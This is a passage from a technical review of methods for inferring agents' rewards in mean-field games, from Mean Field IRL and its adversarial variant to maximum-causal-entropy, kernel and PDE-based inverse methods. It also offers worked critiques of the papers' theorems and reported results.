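2. Compute a best response π^ω to μ̂ under the current reward r_ω, by backward induction.
3. Compare the total reward of the recorded agents under r_ω with the total that π^ω would obtain.
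4. Adjust ω to reduce the difference, and return to step 2.

Written as an objective, the method maximises

L(ω) = E_D[Σₜ γᵗ r_ω(sₜ, aₜ, μ̂ₜ)] − J(μ̂, π^ω)

where E_D is the average over the recorded trajectories. This is the exploitability with its sign reversed, estimated from data. Apart from sampling error, it is never positive, and it is zero exactly when the observed policy is a best response.

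Chen and colleagues (2022) prove a consistency theorem for this objective. As the number of independent trajectories goes to infinity, the equation L(ω) = 0 has the true parameter ω\* as a solution. This holds because the estimated mean field converges to the true one, and the observed policy is, by assumption, a best response to that mean field under the true reward.

This argument does not rule out other solutions. A reward function that is zero everywhere also gives L(ω) = 0, since every policy is then a best response. Chen and colleagues present the theorem as showing that the optimal solution is a consistent estimator of the true parameter, which would require the solution to be unique. Elsewhere they acknowledge that there may be several solutions and say that any of them can explain the data.

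### The smoothed gradient

To improve ω step by step, the algorithm needs to know how L changes with ω. Exact best responses make this awkward. The best action stays the same over a range of parameters and then switches abruptly, so the policy has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues replace it with a Boltzmann policy, which makes better actions more likely:

π̃ₜ(a | s) = exp(Q̃(t, s, a)/β) / Σₐ′ exp(Q̃(t, s, a′)/β)

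Here Q̃(t, s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s at time t and following π̃ afterwards. As β approaches zero, π̃ approaches an exact best response. (The paper uses β for the inverse of this quantity.) The gradient of the policy is

∇π̃ₜ(a | s) = (1/β) π̃ₜ(a | s) [∇Q̃(t, s, a) − Σₐ′ π̃ₜ(a′ | s) ∇Q̃(t, s, a′)]

so a change in ω makes an action more likely if it raises the value of that action by more than the average. The gradient of the value is

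∇Q̃(t, s, a) = ∇r_ω(s, a, μ̂ₜ) + γ E_s′ Σₐ′ [Q̃(t+1, s′, a′) ∇π̃ₜ₊₁(a′ | s′) + π̃ₜ₊₁(a′ | s′) ∇Q̃(t+1, s′, a′)]

The three terms are the effects of ω on the immediate reward, on the agent's later choices, and on the value of those choices. The algorithm computes them backward from the last step. If the transition function is unknown, it averages over next states drawn from a simulator. In long games, it can limit this computation to a fixed number of steps ahead and take the remaining gradients from the previous update.

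The consistency theorem covers the exact objective, but smoothing that objective can change the inferred reward considerably. Suppose that agents in the two-site game choose without randomness, so that 80.25% of them are at A and both sites are equally good. Let d be the inferred reward of A minus that of B. The exact objective is 0.8025d − max(d, 0). It is largest at d = 0, which gives the true value c = 2 when v is known. With β = 1, the value used in all of the paper's experiments, the smoothed objective is 0.8025d − d/(1 + e^(−d)). It is largest at d ≈ 0.65, which gives c = 1.19. More data would not correct this error, but a smaller β would, because the bias depends on the size of the rewards relative to β.

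### Five games and a battle

The experiments used the five simulated games already mentioned, each with 100 agents, 50 time steps and a discount factor of 0.99. In the investment game, a firm's product has a quality from 0 to 9, and the firm can pay to raise it by a random amount. In the malware game, an agent's infection gets worse at random unless the agent gives up some reward to reset it to zero, and an infection reduces the agent's reward more when the average infection is higher.

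Chen and colleagues found that Mean Field IRL came close to the true behaviour in all five games when given between one and ten runs of each as data. For the test with changed transitions, they used the rewards inferred from ten runs. In the investment game, they raised the average quality at which further improvement becomes harder from 4 to 5. In the malware game, they made infections worsen by larger amounts. In rock-paper-scissors and the left-right game, they gave agents a 20% chance of moving at random.

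The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for the changed games, averaged over ten repetitions. "Population-level" refers to Yang and colleagues' method. The policy deviation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies that the true and the inferred reward lead to, summed over all time steps and states. It is 0 if the policies are identical. The return is the expected total reward under the true reward function.

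| Game | Deviation, Mean Field IRL | Deviation, population-level | Return, true reward | Return, Mean Field IRL | Return, population-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.305 | 1.130 | −35.05 | −35.54 | −35.92 |
| Malware | 0.411 | 1.466 | −18.06 | −18.52 | −19.15 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 7.089 | 7.550 | 94.27 | 93.58 | 93.21 |
| Virus | 1.544 | 1.892 | −1.17 | −1.61 | −1.55 |
| Left-right | 0.683 | 0.734 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.55 |

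Mean Field IRL had the smaller policy deviation in every game, by a wide margin in investment and malware and a narrow one in rock-paper-scissors. Each deviation is a sum of many terms, about 500 in the investment game. If the population-level method's 1.130 were spread evenly over those terms, it would be equivalent to choosing between two actions with odds of 53 to 47 when the correct odds were 50 to 50. The 7.089 in rock-paper-scissors is a sum of about 150 terms and corresponds to odds of about 65 to 35.

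The two methods differ much less in their returns than in their policy deviations. Their returns differ by about 1% in the investment game, and the population-level method has a slightly better return in the virus and left-right games. An inferred reward can evidently lead to a noticeably different policy with little loss of return.

The returns are also hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions of the games. In the left-right game, each agent's reward is minus the share of the population at its position. The average reward is therefore at most −0.5 per step, and the best possible return over 50 discounted steps is about −19.7, but the reported value is −0.52. In rock-paper-scissors, the average reward cannot exceed 1 per step, so the return cannot exceed about 39, but the reported value is 94.27. The figures may be on a different scale. They can support comparisons within a game, but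 their absolute size means little.

The investment game has a further problem, because its score compares socially optimal policies, which depend on a part of the reward that cannot be inferred from equilibrium data. Each firm's reward includes −0.2 times the average quality of all products. No single firm can change this average, so the term has no effect on equilibrium behaviour, but it determines the social optimum. When every product improves by one level, each firm gains 0.03 per step from its own quality and loses 0.2 from the average, so a planner would let no firm invest.

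The largest test was a battle between two groups of 64 agents on a grid. An agent received a reward of 5 for destroying an opponent, 0.2 for attacking one and −1 for being hit, with small penalties for moving and for attacking an empty square. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for attacking far from one's own group, so that the reward depended on the mean field. Each agent received its own reward in one version and its group's average reward in the other. A multi-agent learning algorithm produced the behaviour from which the reward was inferred.

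Mean Field IRL was more accurate than the population-level method when agents had individual rewards, and it needed fewer runs in both versions. The battle is more complex than the five small games but fits the theory less well. The researchers did not report checking that the trained agents had reached an equilibrium. An agent's prospects also depend on where its opponents are, which the mean field of its own group does not describe.

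### Allowing for imperfect choices

A method that assumes exact optimality can infer the wrong reward when agents make mistakes. If the data contain even one action that is clearly worse under the true reward, the true reward no longer gives L(ω) = 0. In the two-site game with logistic choice, 60% of agents are at A and 40% at B. For both choices to be optimal, the sites must be equally good, which gives c = 2.68 instead of the true value of 2. The smoothed objective with β = 1 gives c = 2.34.

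Chen and colleagues (2021) add that assuming exact optimality may not give a definite prediction either. When two sites are equally good, any division of the agents between them is a best response, so the inferred reward doesn't determine which site an agent will choose.

Mean-Field Adversarial IRL therefore assumes that the data come from an entropy-regularised equilibrium. With a weight β on entropy, the best response to a given mean field is unique:

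π̃ₜ(a | s) = exp(Q(t, s, a)/β) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(t, s, a′)/β)

The formula resembles the Boltzmann policy of Mean Field IRL, but Q now also includes the value of randomness in the agent's later choices. Chen and colleagues set β = 1, which loses no generality because doubling both β and all rewards leaves behaviour unchanged. For the same reason, behaviour alone cannot distinguish careless agents with strong preferences from careful agents with weak ones.

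In the two-site game, including the entropy changes the objective to m̂d − ln(1 + e^d), where m̂ is the observed share at A. This is the average log-probability of the observed choices under the logistic rule. For m̂ = 0.6 it is largest at d = 0.405, which gives the correct c = 2. Assuming randomness where there is none is just as serious a mistake as ignoring it. If the agents choose without randomness, so that m̂ = 0.8025, the same objective gives c = 0.25 instead of 2. We would wrongly infer that A was much better and that some agents chose B because of noise, when the two sites were equally good.

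### From trajectories to a likelihood

With entropy in the objective, Chen and colleagues can relate the probability of a whole trajectory τ to its total reward:

p(τ) ∝ μ₀(s₀) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) · exp(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, μₜ))

The first two factors come from the environment, and the last comes from the agent's preferences. If the environment makes two trajectories equally likely and one earns one unit more reward, the higher-reward trajectory is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Chen and colleagues prove that when the mean field is fixed at its equilibrium value, the equilibrium policy comes closer to this distribution than any other policy does.

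The match is exact when each action has only one possible outcome, as in the two-site game. It is only approximate when outcomes depend partly on chance, as in the investment game. This is because the formula gives extra weight to trajectories in which an investment happened to pay off well, even though firms can't control their luck.

Inference then means choosing ω so that the recorded trajectories are as probable as possible. Without the substitution described earlier, this would be intractable, because each candidate reward implies its own equilibrium mean field μ^ω. There is no formula for μ^ω, and both the rewards and the transitions depend on it. Putting the observed μ̂ in its place removes ω from the transition probabilities and leaves

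L̂(ω) = E_D[Σₜ r_ω(sₜ, aₜ, μ̂ₜ)] − ln Z(ω)

where Z(ω) is the sum of exp(total reward) over possible trajectories, weighted by how likely the environment makes them. This is the standard objective of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning for a single agent.

Chen and colleagues recognise that the simplified likelihood is misspecified because it treats the policy and the mean field as independent. They give a theorem that, with unlimited data, the gradient of L̂ is zero at some ω that maximises the original likelihood. As with Mean Field IRL, this does not rule out other solutions. The paper also defines Z as a sum over only the recorded trajectories. Taken literally, this definition would mean that a reward giving every recorded trajectory the same total maximises the objective, so the sum has to include trajectories that nobody followed.

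### The discriminator and the sampler

Computing Z exactly is usually impossible because there are too many possible trajectories. The adversarial part of the method avoids the calculation by training two models in turn. It adapts a single-agent technique called Adversarial IRL.

The sampler is a policy π_θ, with separate parameters for each time step, that generates artificial trajectories. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given state and action come from the real record:

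D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a, μ̂ₜ)) / [exp(f(s, a, μ̂ₜ)) + π_θ(a | s)]

The function f is the candidate reward. (Both versions of the paper print π_θ inside the exponent, which is inconsistent with the equation that follows it.) Training the discriminator raises f for choices that are more common in the record than in the artificial data, and lowers it for the others. The sampler then learns to maximise the expected sum of

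ln D − ln(1 − D) = f − ln π_θ

which is reward plus entropy. Each round of training therefore moves the sampler towards the entropy-regularised best response to the current f, with the mean field still fixed at μ̂.

When the artificial choices match the real ones, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so D = 1/2 everywhere. In the two-site game, this means f(A) = ln 0.6 and f(B) = ln 0.4. Their difference, 0.405, is the true difference in reward at the observed mean field.

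In longer games, f may also include part of the value of the state that an action leads to. To separate this value from the reward, Chen and colleagues write f as r_ω(s, a, μ) + g(s′, μ′) − g(s, μ), where g is a second neural network, and keep only r_ω as the inferred reward. Adding g(s′, μ′) − g(s, μ) to the reward does not change the equilibria.

### How well the adversarial method performed

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the same five games, but with data from entropy-regularised equilibria with β = 1. They computed an individual's best response to the true mean field under the inferred reward and compared it with the observed policy, which is a more direct test than comparing social optima.

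With 10 to 100 trajectories as data, the adversarial method came closest to the observed behaviour in all five games. It also had the smallest policy deviations after a change in the transitions, using rewards inferred from 100 trajectories:

| Game | Adversarial | Mean Field IRL | Population-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| Malware | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.54 |
| Virus | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
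| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.11 | 6.56 | 6.47 |
| Left-right | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The advantage is large in the investment game and small in the virus game and rock-paper-scissors. The returns are less favourable to the method than the paper suggests. Chen and colleagues measure how far each method's return is from that of the observed behaviour, which was −35.87 in the investment game. The return was −35.92 with Mean Field IRL and −35.19 with the adversarial method, so Mean Field IRL was closer, as it was in the malware game. A higher return does not mean a better match, because agents who value randomness do not maximise reward alone.

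The test was also easier than predicting how a population would react to new conditions. Chen and colleagues computed the new mean field from the true reward and gave it to each method, so the method only had to find an individual's response to it. In a real application, nobody would know the new mean field in advance. An error in the inferred reward would change the predicted mean field, which would in turn change the predicted choices.

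A third experiment reduced the randomness in the data. With β = 0, meaning exact optimality, Mean Field IRL had slightly smaller policy deviations in all five games. With β = 0.1, the adversarial method had smaller deviations in all five, for example 0.31 against 0.39 in the investment game and 7.09 against 8.40 in rock-paper-scissors. This suggests that the adversarial method does better when the data contain even a little noise.

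However, some of these figures also appear in the 2022 paper as results of a different experiment. The adversarial method's five deviations at β = 0.1 are 0.31, 0.41, 1.54, 7.09 and 0.68. After rounding, these deviations and their reported spreads between repetitions are identical to those of Mean Field IRL in the changed games, although the two experiments used different methods, data and transitions. In all five games, the returns of the observed behaviour at β = 0 also match those listed for the true reward in the 2022 table. This many matches can't plausibly be a coincidence, so at least one of the tables probably contains figures from the wrong experiment. Until someone repeats the experiments, neither the comparison at low noise nor the 2022 results for changed transitions are reliable evidence.

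## Which methods are proved to converge, and to what?

The theorems behind Mean Field IRL and its adversarial successor describe the solution of an optimisation problem, but they do not prove that training a neural network will find it. Three later papers prove convergence for simpler classes of reward. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2024) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that agents discount the future. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) allows a more flexible class of rewards. Alkır and colleagues treat agents that maximise their long-run average reward.

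The main results concern stationary games with finitely many states and actions and no last step. Because trajectories in these games never end, the likelihood of a whole trajectory, which Chen and colleagues used, is no longer well defined. The three papers instead use the principle of maximum causal entropy.

### The most random policy that matches the data

Suppose the reward is r(s, a, μ) = θ·f(s, a, μ), where f is a list of features that the observer chooses and θ is a list of unknown weights. From the recorded trajectories, the observer estimates the mean field μᴱ and the expected discounted total of each feature. The task is then to find the policy that maximises the causal entropy

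H(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (−ln π(aₜ | sₜ))]

under two constraints:

- Stationarity: if everyone follows π, the mean field stays at μᴱ.
- Feature matching: π produces the same expected discounted total of every feature as the observed policy.

"Causal" means that the entropy of each action depends only on what has happened so far, and not on future states.

Any policy that meets both constraints is an equilibrium policy under the agents' true reward, provided that this reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. The policy's expected total reward is the weights θ multiplied by the feature totals, so it earns as much as the observed policy, which was a best response. The stationarity constraint ensures that the consistency condition holds. The argument works for any θ, so the observer doesn't need to know the true weights.

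These papers use entropy only to choose among the policies that match. They assume an ordinary equilibrium, whereas Chen and colleagues (2021) assumed that the agents themselves value randomness. The selected policy can therefore differ a lot from the observed one. For example, in the two-site game without randomness, with 80.25% of agents at A, every agent might stay at its own site forever. If the features record only how often agents choose A, the method returns a policy of choosing A with probability 0.8025 in every period. This policy is also an equilibrium because the sites are equally good, but it makes about 32% of agents change site each period.

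All three papers take μᴱ and the feature totals as known. The assumption about μᴱ matters because, as Anahtarci and colleagues (2024) point out, an algorithm that could also choose the mean field might match the feature totals at a different mean field, and the result need not be an equilibrium. They call the analysis of estimation errors straightforward and leave it out. The two later papers list finite-sample analysis as future work.

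### Occupation measures and the dual problem

Feature matching is not a convex constraint on the policy, because a policy affects later features through every state it leads to. The three papers therefore work with the occupation measure

d(s, a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which is the discounted share of time an agent spends in state s taking action a. For a policy that keeps μᴱ stationary, d(s, a) = μᴱ(s)π(a | s), so dividing by μᴱ(s) gives the policy back. Apart from constant factors, the problem becomes to maximise −Σ d(s, a) ln(d(s, a)/μᴱ(s)) subject to

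Σ d(s, a) f(s, a, μᴱ) = f̄ᴱ

Σₐ d(s, a) = μᴱ(s) for every s

Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a, μᴱ) = μᴱ(s′) for every s′

where f̄ᴱ is the observed average of the features. The objective is concave and the constraints are linear, so there are no misleading local optima.

To solve the problem, we can attach a multiplier to each constraint: θ to the features, λ(s) to the share in each state and w(s′) to the flow into each state. For fixed multipliers, the best occupation measure is d\*(s, a) = exp(ℓ(s, a))/Z, where

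ℓ(s, a) = ln μᴱ(s) + θ·f(s, a, μᴱ) + λ(s) + Σ w(s′)[P(s′ | s, a, μᴱ) − μᴱ(s′)]

and Z is the sum of exp(ℓ(s, a)) over all states and actions. Substituting d\* back leaves the dual problem, which is to minimise

h(θ, λ, w) = ln Z − θ·f̄ᴱ − Σ λ(s)μᴱ(s)

without any constraints. The term ln Z is the log-partition function. It plays the same role as the intractable ln Z(ω) in Chen and colleagues' likelihood, but here the sum has only one term for each state and action, so a computer can evaluate it exactly.

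The reward weights are thus the multipliers of the feature constraints. The gradient of h with respect to θ is the feature average under d\* minus the observed average. Gradient descent therefore raises a feature's weight when the current policy produces it too rarely and lowers it when the policy produces it too often. The multiplier w(s′) acts like the value of arriving in state s′.

### A correct policy with the wrong weights

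If the agents value randomness with entropy weight β = 1, their true weights are one solution of the dual. If they are exact optimisers, the multipliers need not resemble the true weights, even when the policy is correct. The adversarial method's likelihood objective led to the same error in the two-site game, where an observer would mistake exact optimisers' indifference for a preference for A.

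Alkır and colleagues prove that the recovered policy and μᴱ form an equilibrium under the agents' true reward, although they describe it as an equilibrium "under the recovered reward". Under the recovered weights, the policy is generally a randomised response, and an agent could do better by always taking the best action.

The two-site game also shows that the data may not determine the weights. Choosing A is the same as arriving at A, so the feature constraint repeats the flow constraint. When 60% of agents are at A, the data determine only that A's advantage from θ·f and its advantage from w add up to 0.405. One exact solution has θ = 0, so the reward plays no part in it.

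### How fast the linear method converges

Anahtarci and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent with a small enough constant step η converges to the minimum of the dual. After k steps, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most D²/(2ηk), where D is the initial distance from the minimiser. They also prove a faster, geometric rate, with the bound on the distance from the minimiser shrinking by a constant factor at every step. This rate requires the features, transition probabilities and state indicators to vary enough across states and actions to determine every multiplier uniquely.

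No game can satisfy this requirement as stated. Adding the same constant to every w(s′) leaves ℓ unchanged, because the transition probabilities and the population shares both sum to one. The dual is therefore flat in at least one direction, and the paper's example of a game that meets the requirement is wrong. Alkır and colleagues repair the argument by requiring the λ(s) to sum to zero and the w(s′) to do the same, which removes the flat directions without changing the policy. They then obtain a geometric rate under a corrected condition.

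The corrected condition is still hard to satisfy. With k features, n states and m actions, it requires at least k + 2(n−1) independent differences between state–action pairs, and only nm − 1 exist. With two actions, it can therefore hold for at most one feature. Both papers test the linear method on games with two actions and three features, so the geometric rate does not apply to their examples.

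### Computing an equilibrium to test on

Anahtarci and colleagues (2024) needed an equilibrium to test the method. The usual loop of best responses and population updates is guaranteed to converge only under restrictive conditions, so they rewrote the forward problem as a game between two artificial players. One chooses the occupation measure d to maximise total reward, given μ. The other chooses μ, given d, subject to μ(s′) = Σ d(s, a)P(s′ | s, a, μ), and the modeller can give this second player almost any convenient objective.

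This is a generalised Nash equilibrium problem (GNEP) because each player's choice limits the other's options. Any equilibrium between the two players is a mean-field equilibrium of the original game. An interior-point algorithm solves both players' optimality conditions as one system of equations, so it avoids the oscillation that can keep the best-response loop from converging.

The convergence proof for this algorithm requires a certain matrix of derivatives to be invertible at every point the algorithm might reach. The researchers acknowledge that this is hard to check, and suggest using a pseudo-inverse and monitoring whether the errors in the equations go to zero. They also assume each transition probability is a convex function of μ. Since the probabilities must sum to one, this forces them to be linear in μ over all population distributions, so the method's extra generality is mainly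 in the rewards.

Their example is a malware game with two states, healthy and infected. A healthy agent that does nothing becomes infected with probability 0.9, and a repair makes any agent healthy. Being infected lowers an agent's reward by 0.2 plus the infected share of the population, a repair lowers it by 0.4, and the discount factor is 0.8. The algorithm found an equilibrium with 35% of agents infected, in which infected agents always repair and healthy agents do nothing with probability 0.61. Solving the game by hand gives 35.6% and 0.613, so the result is accurate to within about 0.01. Healthy agents are indifferent between their two actions at this equilibrium. Agents are also indifferent in the two-site game without randomness, where the plain loop never settles.

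### What the malware tests measure

Given the statistics of this equilibrium, the inverse method returned a policy in which healthy agents do nothing with probability 0.6093. Anahtarci and colleagues (2024) attribute the match with the observed policy to their choice of features. The features fix the overall rate of repair, and together with the stationary mean field this leaves only one possible policy, so entropy plays no part in selecting it. They note that with other features the recovered policy could be quite different from the observed one and still be an equilibrium.

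Alkır and colleagues use a malware game with ten levels of severity, from 0 to 0.9. Doing nothing moves an agent at random to its current level or a worse one, and repair returns it to 0. The reward is

r = −0.1x − x·μ_av − 0.4a

where x is the agent's severity, μ_av is the population's average severity, and a is 1 for repair. In equilibrium, agents repair at 0.5 and above and do nothing below. After 80,000 steps of gradient descent, the recovered policy repaired with probability 0.86 at level 0.5, where the true probability is 1. This was the largest error.

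In this game the known mean field determines the policy, even without the features. For instance, the shares at levels 0.4 to 0.9 are all 0.0728, so every agent at 0.5 or above must act, because inaction there would make the shares rise with severity. The exact solution of the optimisation problem is therefore the observed policy, and the error of 0.14 comes from stopping the algorithm early.

It could never have finished, because the formula for d\* gives every action a positive probability, while the observed policy gives some actions probability zero. No finite multipliers reproduce that policy, so the dual has no minimiser, and the convergence rates do not apply because they assume one exists. The two-state example has the same problem, since infected agents there always repair. The computed policy still approaches the right one as the multipliers grow, but there is no guarantee of how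 fast.

The ten-state example also shows that observed behaviour can leave the weights undetermined. At the observed mean field, μ_av is always 0.317, so the first two features are proportional. The true weights, −0.1 and −1, therefore give exactly the same rewards as −0.417 and 0, which describe agents that do not care about the severity of others' infections. If the average severity halved, the loss per unit of severity would fall to 0.26 under the true weights but stay at 0.417 under the alternative. Alkır and colleagues report the recovered policy for this example but not the recovered weights.

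### Rewards in a kernel space

A weighted sum of a few features may be too simple to describe what agents want. Anahtarci and colleagues (2025) instead take the reward from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two situations z = (s, a, μ) and z′ are, and the reward is built from similarities to reference situations:

r(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ)

The reward can then be a highly non-linear function of the state, the action and the mean field, but it remains linear in the coefficients αᵢ.

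For fixed multipliers, finding the most random matching policy becomes an ordinary decision problem with an entropy bonus. Its reward is λ(s) + h(s, a, μᴱ), where h now stands for a function in the kernel space and λ(s) is the multiplier that keeps the mean field in place. The solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations

Q(s, a) = λ(s) + h(s, a, μᴱ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, μᴱ) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

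and the policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The fitted reward thus includes a bonus λ(s) for being in each state, which the observer did not choose as part of the reward class.

The algorithm adjusts λ and h by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood, the average log-probability of the observed actions. Anahtarci and colleagues (2025) prove that wherever the gradient is zero, the policy solves the original problem. Any such point is a global maximum because the log-likelihood is the negative of the dual function and therefore concave.

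They also prove that the gradient changes smoothly, which gives a safe step size of 1/L with L = K²(1+γ)/(1−γ)³, where K is the largest norm of a feature vector. The step becomes very small as γ approaches 1, and raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 divides it by nearly 9,000.

In a test on a traffic-routing game where drivers' preferences between routes reverse depending on their state, the error in the recovered policy was more than ten times smaller than with a linear reward with a similar number of parameters. Part of this advantage may come from the matching constraint itself. With a Gaussian kernel, for example, the features of different state–action pairs are linearly independent, so only the observed policy can match all the feature averages. The observer's input then already contains the policy that the algorithm is supposed to recover, and the algorithm adds only a reward to go with it.

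The same paper treats finite-horizon games with a mean field that changes over time. The researchers prove that the problem cannot be put in log-likelihood form for these games, so they minimise the convex dual directly, again with a convergence guarantee.

### Losing the discount factor

These results depend on a discount factor γ < 1. Suppose two functions Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most δ. Their values V₁ and V₂ then also differ by at most δ, so after one application of the soft Bellman equation the new functions differ by at most γδ. Repeating the step therefore converges to the same solution from any starting function.

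An agent that maximises its long-run average reward does not discount future rewards, so γ = 1 and the difference between two Q-functions need not shrink. If Q₂ equals Q₁ plus 5 everywhere, the two will still differ by 5 after any number of steps. The average-reward problem determines values only up to an added constant.

Alkır and colleagues restore the contraction by assuming that the transitions contain some randomness that no agent can avoid. Specifically, they assume a function ξ(s′), with a total between 0 and 1, such that P(s′ | s, a, μ) ≥ ξ(s′) for every state, action and mean field. They then replace P with P − ξ in the soft Bellman equation. This removes the term Σ ξ(s′)V(s′), which is the same for every state and action, so all values shift equally and the policy is unchanged. The remaining probabilities sum to 1 − Σ ξ(s′), which acts as the discount factor.

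This condition excludes games in which agents fully control where they go. In the two-site game, an agent that chooses A is never at B in the next period, so ξ must be zero. If each agent had a 20% chance of being sent to a random site whatever it chose, the contraction factor would be 0.8.

Both the linear and the kernel versions of the theory also assume that each policy leads to a single long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. The ten-state malware game does not strictly satisfy this assumption, because if agents repaired only at severity 0, those at 0 and those at 0.9 would never change state. The observed policy does not have this problem.

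With the contraction restored, Alkır and colleagues prove that the gradient of the log-likelihood goes to zero under gradient ascent. They tested the kernel version on a game in which customers choose between two service providers. A customer's state is their current provider and their preferred one. The reward is 0.1 ln m − 0.05m², where m is the chosen provider's market share, minus 0.3 for switching, minus 0.1 for using the less preferred provider, and plus 0.05 for provider 1. The next state is random 20% of the time. In equilibrium, provider 1 has 70% of the market, and the only customers who switch are those who use provider 2 but prefer provider 1.

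After 80,000 steps, the recovered policy's largest error was 0.065, with customers who should always switch doing so with probability 0.935. The gradient's norm was 0.016, well below the theorem's bound of 0.14 for the best step of a run this long. As in the malware games, the observed policy is deterministic, so the policy the multipliers produce can approach it but never equal it.

The test does not show whether the method recovers the non-linear effect of market share, because all eight reference situations used the same mean field, with shares of 70% and 30%.

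## What can be recovered when only population-level measurements are available?

The methods described so far need data on agents' actions, but an observer often has only counts of people in different places, and perhaps the crowd's speed. Most work on this problem uses continuous time and space, and infers a cost that agents minimise, which is the negative of a reward.

### The backward and the forward equation

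Suppose an agent at position X chooses a velocity α, while random noise W also pushes it around:

dX = α dt + √2 dW

The agent pays ½|α|² per unit of time for its effort, plus a running cost F(x, μ) that depends on its position x and on the population density μ. At the final time T it pays a terminal cost G(x, μ). Let u(x, t) be the lowest expected cost from time t until the end for an agent at x, so that u is the value function with its sign reversed. An equilibrium then satisfies two equations:

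−∂u/∂t − Δu + ½|∇u|² = F(x, μ), with u = G(x, μ) at time T

∂μ/∂t − Δμ − div(μ∇u) = 0, with μ = μ₀ at time 0

Liu, Lo and Zhang (2025), in *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games*, a book on the subject, derive both from the agent's decision problem. The first is the continuous form of the Bellman equation, and its terms have the following meanings:

- −∂u/∂t is the rate at which the remaining cost falls as time passes.
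- Δu compares u at a point with its average nearby. It is positive where random pushes raise the expected cost.
- ½|∇u|² is the net saving from deliberate movement. The best velocity is −∇u, straight towards lower remaining cost. It reduces that cost at the rate |∇u|², and half of the reduction pays for the effort.
- F is the running cost.

The remaining cost therefore falls at a rate equal to the running cost, plus the effect of noise, minus the saving from movement.

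The second equation is the continuous form of the population update equation. The density at a point changes because noise spreads agents out (the term Δμ) and because agents move at velocity −∇u (the term div(μ∇u)).

### What densities leave open

As in the two-site game, constant densities do not show whether anyone is moving. If a crowd is spread evenly around a circular corridor, the counts are the same whether everyone stands still, everyone walks clockwise at the same speed, or half the crowd walks each way.

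The equations rule out both kinds of walking. Agents always move towards a lower remaining cost, which cannot keep falling all the way around a circle. Agents at the same place and time also choose the same velocity, so there cannot be two opposing streams. If the density is positive everywhere and the effort cost and the noise are known, the changes in density determine the velocity at every moment. The second equation can then be solved for u, up to a constant. But this follows from the model's assumptions, and a real crowd might still contain two streams of people with different destinations.

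The inferred reward also depends on the assumed noise, so the same density can indicate no preference for a location or a strong one. Suppose that people on a long promenade are always normally distributed around a kiosk, with a standard deviation of 1. If there is no noise, everyone is standing still, and the running cost must be the same everywhere. If the noise term is √(2β) dW, people are constantly pushed away and keep walking back. If they minimise their long-run average cost, the running cost is then a constant plus β²x²/2, where x is the distance from the kiosk. At a distance of 2, it exceeds the cost at the kiosk by 2 if β = 1 and by 0.5 if β = 0.5.

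Even with β = 1, the observer cannot tell whether people are drawn to the kiosk or to each other. The logarithm of a standard normal density is a constant minus x²/2, so a running cost of −ln μ, which is lower in denser crowds, equals x²/2 plus a constant.

### Costs from density and velocity

Ding, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Mean Field Game Inverse Problem*, assume that the observer knows the velocity field v(x, t) as well as the density. The velocity field would reveal a crowd walking clockwise, but not two equal and opposite streams, because their velocities average to zero.

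In their model, movement involves no noise, and the population goes from a given initial density to a given final one. The game is a potential game, so its equilibrium minimises a single function:

∫∫ ½ μ vᵀGv dx dt + ∫ 𝓕(μ) dt

Here G is the ground metric, not the terminal cost. It is a matrix that gives the effort of moving in each direction at each place. For example, walking across the furrows of a ploughed field is harder than walking along them. The function 𝓕 gives the cost of crowding. One version uses an interaction kernel K(x, y), the cost that an agent at y imposes on an agent at x. An agent at x then has a crowding cost of C(x) = ∫ K(x, y) μ(y) dy, and 𝓕 is half the total of this cost over the population, just as the crowding term is halved in the potential of the two-site game.

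These costs show up in how agents accelerate. In one dimension with G = 1, the equilibrium condition is

∂v/∂t + v ∂v/∂x = ∂C/∂x

so agents speed up as they enter places where company is more costly, and slow down where it is cheaper. One could in principle measure accelerations and work back to K, but differentiating noisy data magnifies the errors. Ding and colleagues instead look for a density, a velocity field and an unknown θ (either the metric or the kernel) that minimise

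(a/2)‖μ − μ̂‖² + (b/2)‖v − v̂‖² + (s/2)‖∇θ‖²

where μ̂ and v̂ are the observations. The weights a and b determine how closely the solution must follow the data, and s penalises an unknown that varies abruptly. The solution must also satisfy the equilibrium equations exactly: agents are conserved, they accelerate as the costs require, and Gv is the gradient of a function with one value at each place. The algorithm alternates between improving the three unknowns and increasing the penalties for equations that they violate. Because the equations multiply unknowns together, the problem is not convex, and the algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

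The method recovers either the metric G or the kernel K, but never both at once. Recovering both would require further information, because doubling G and K together leaves all the equilibrium equations satisfied. Adding a constant to K changes nothing either, because it raises the cost of company equally everywhere. The researchers therefore gave the algorithm the true value of the unknown at one grid point in one-dimensional tests and along one line of the grid in two-dimensional tests.

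The density also limits how much detail of the kernel K can be recovered. If K depends only on distance, each of its wavelengths affects behaviour in proportion to how much the density varies at that wavelength. An evenly spread crowd therefore gives no information about K, and a smoothly varying one gives little about K's fine structure, so the smoothness penalty largely determines that part of the estimate.

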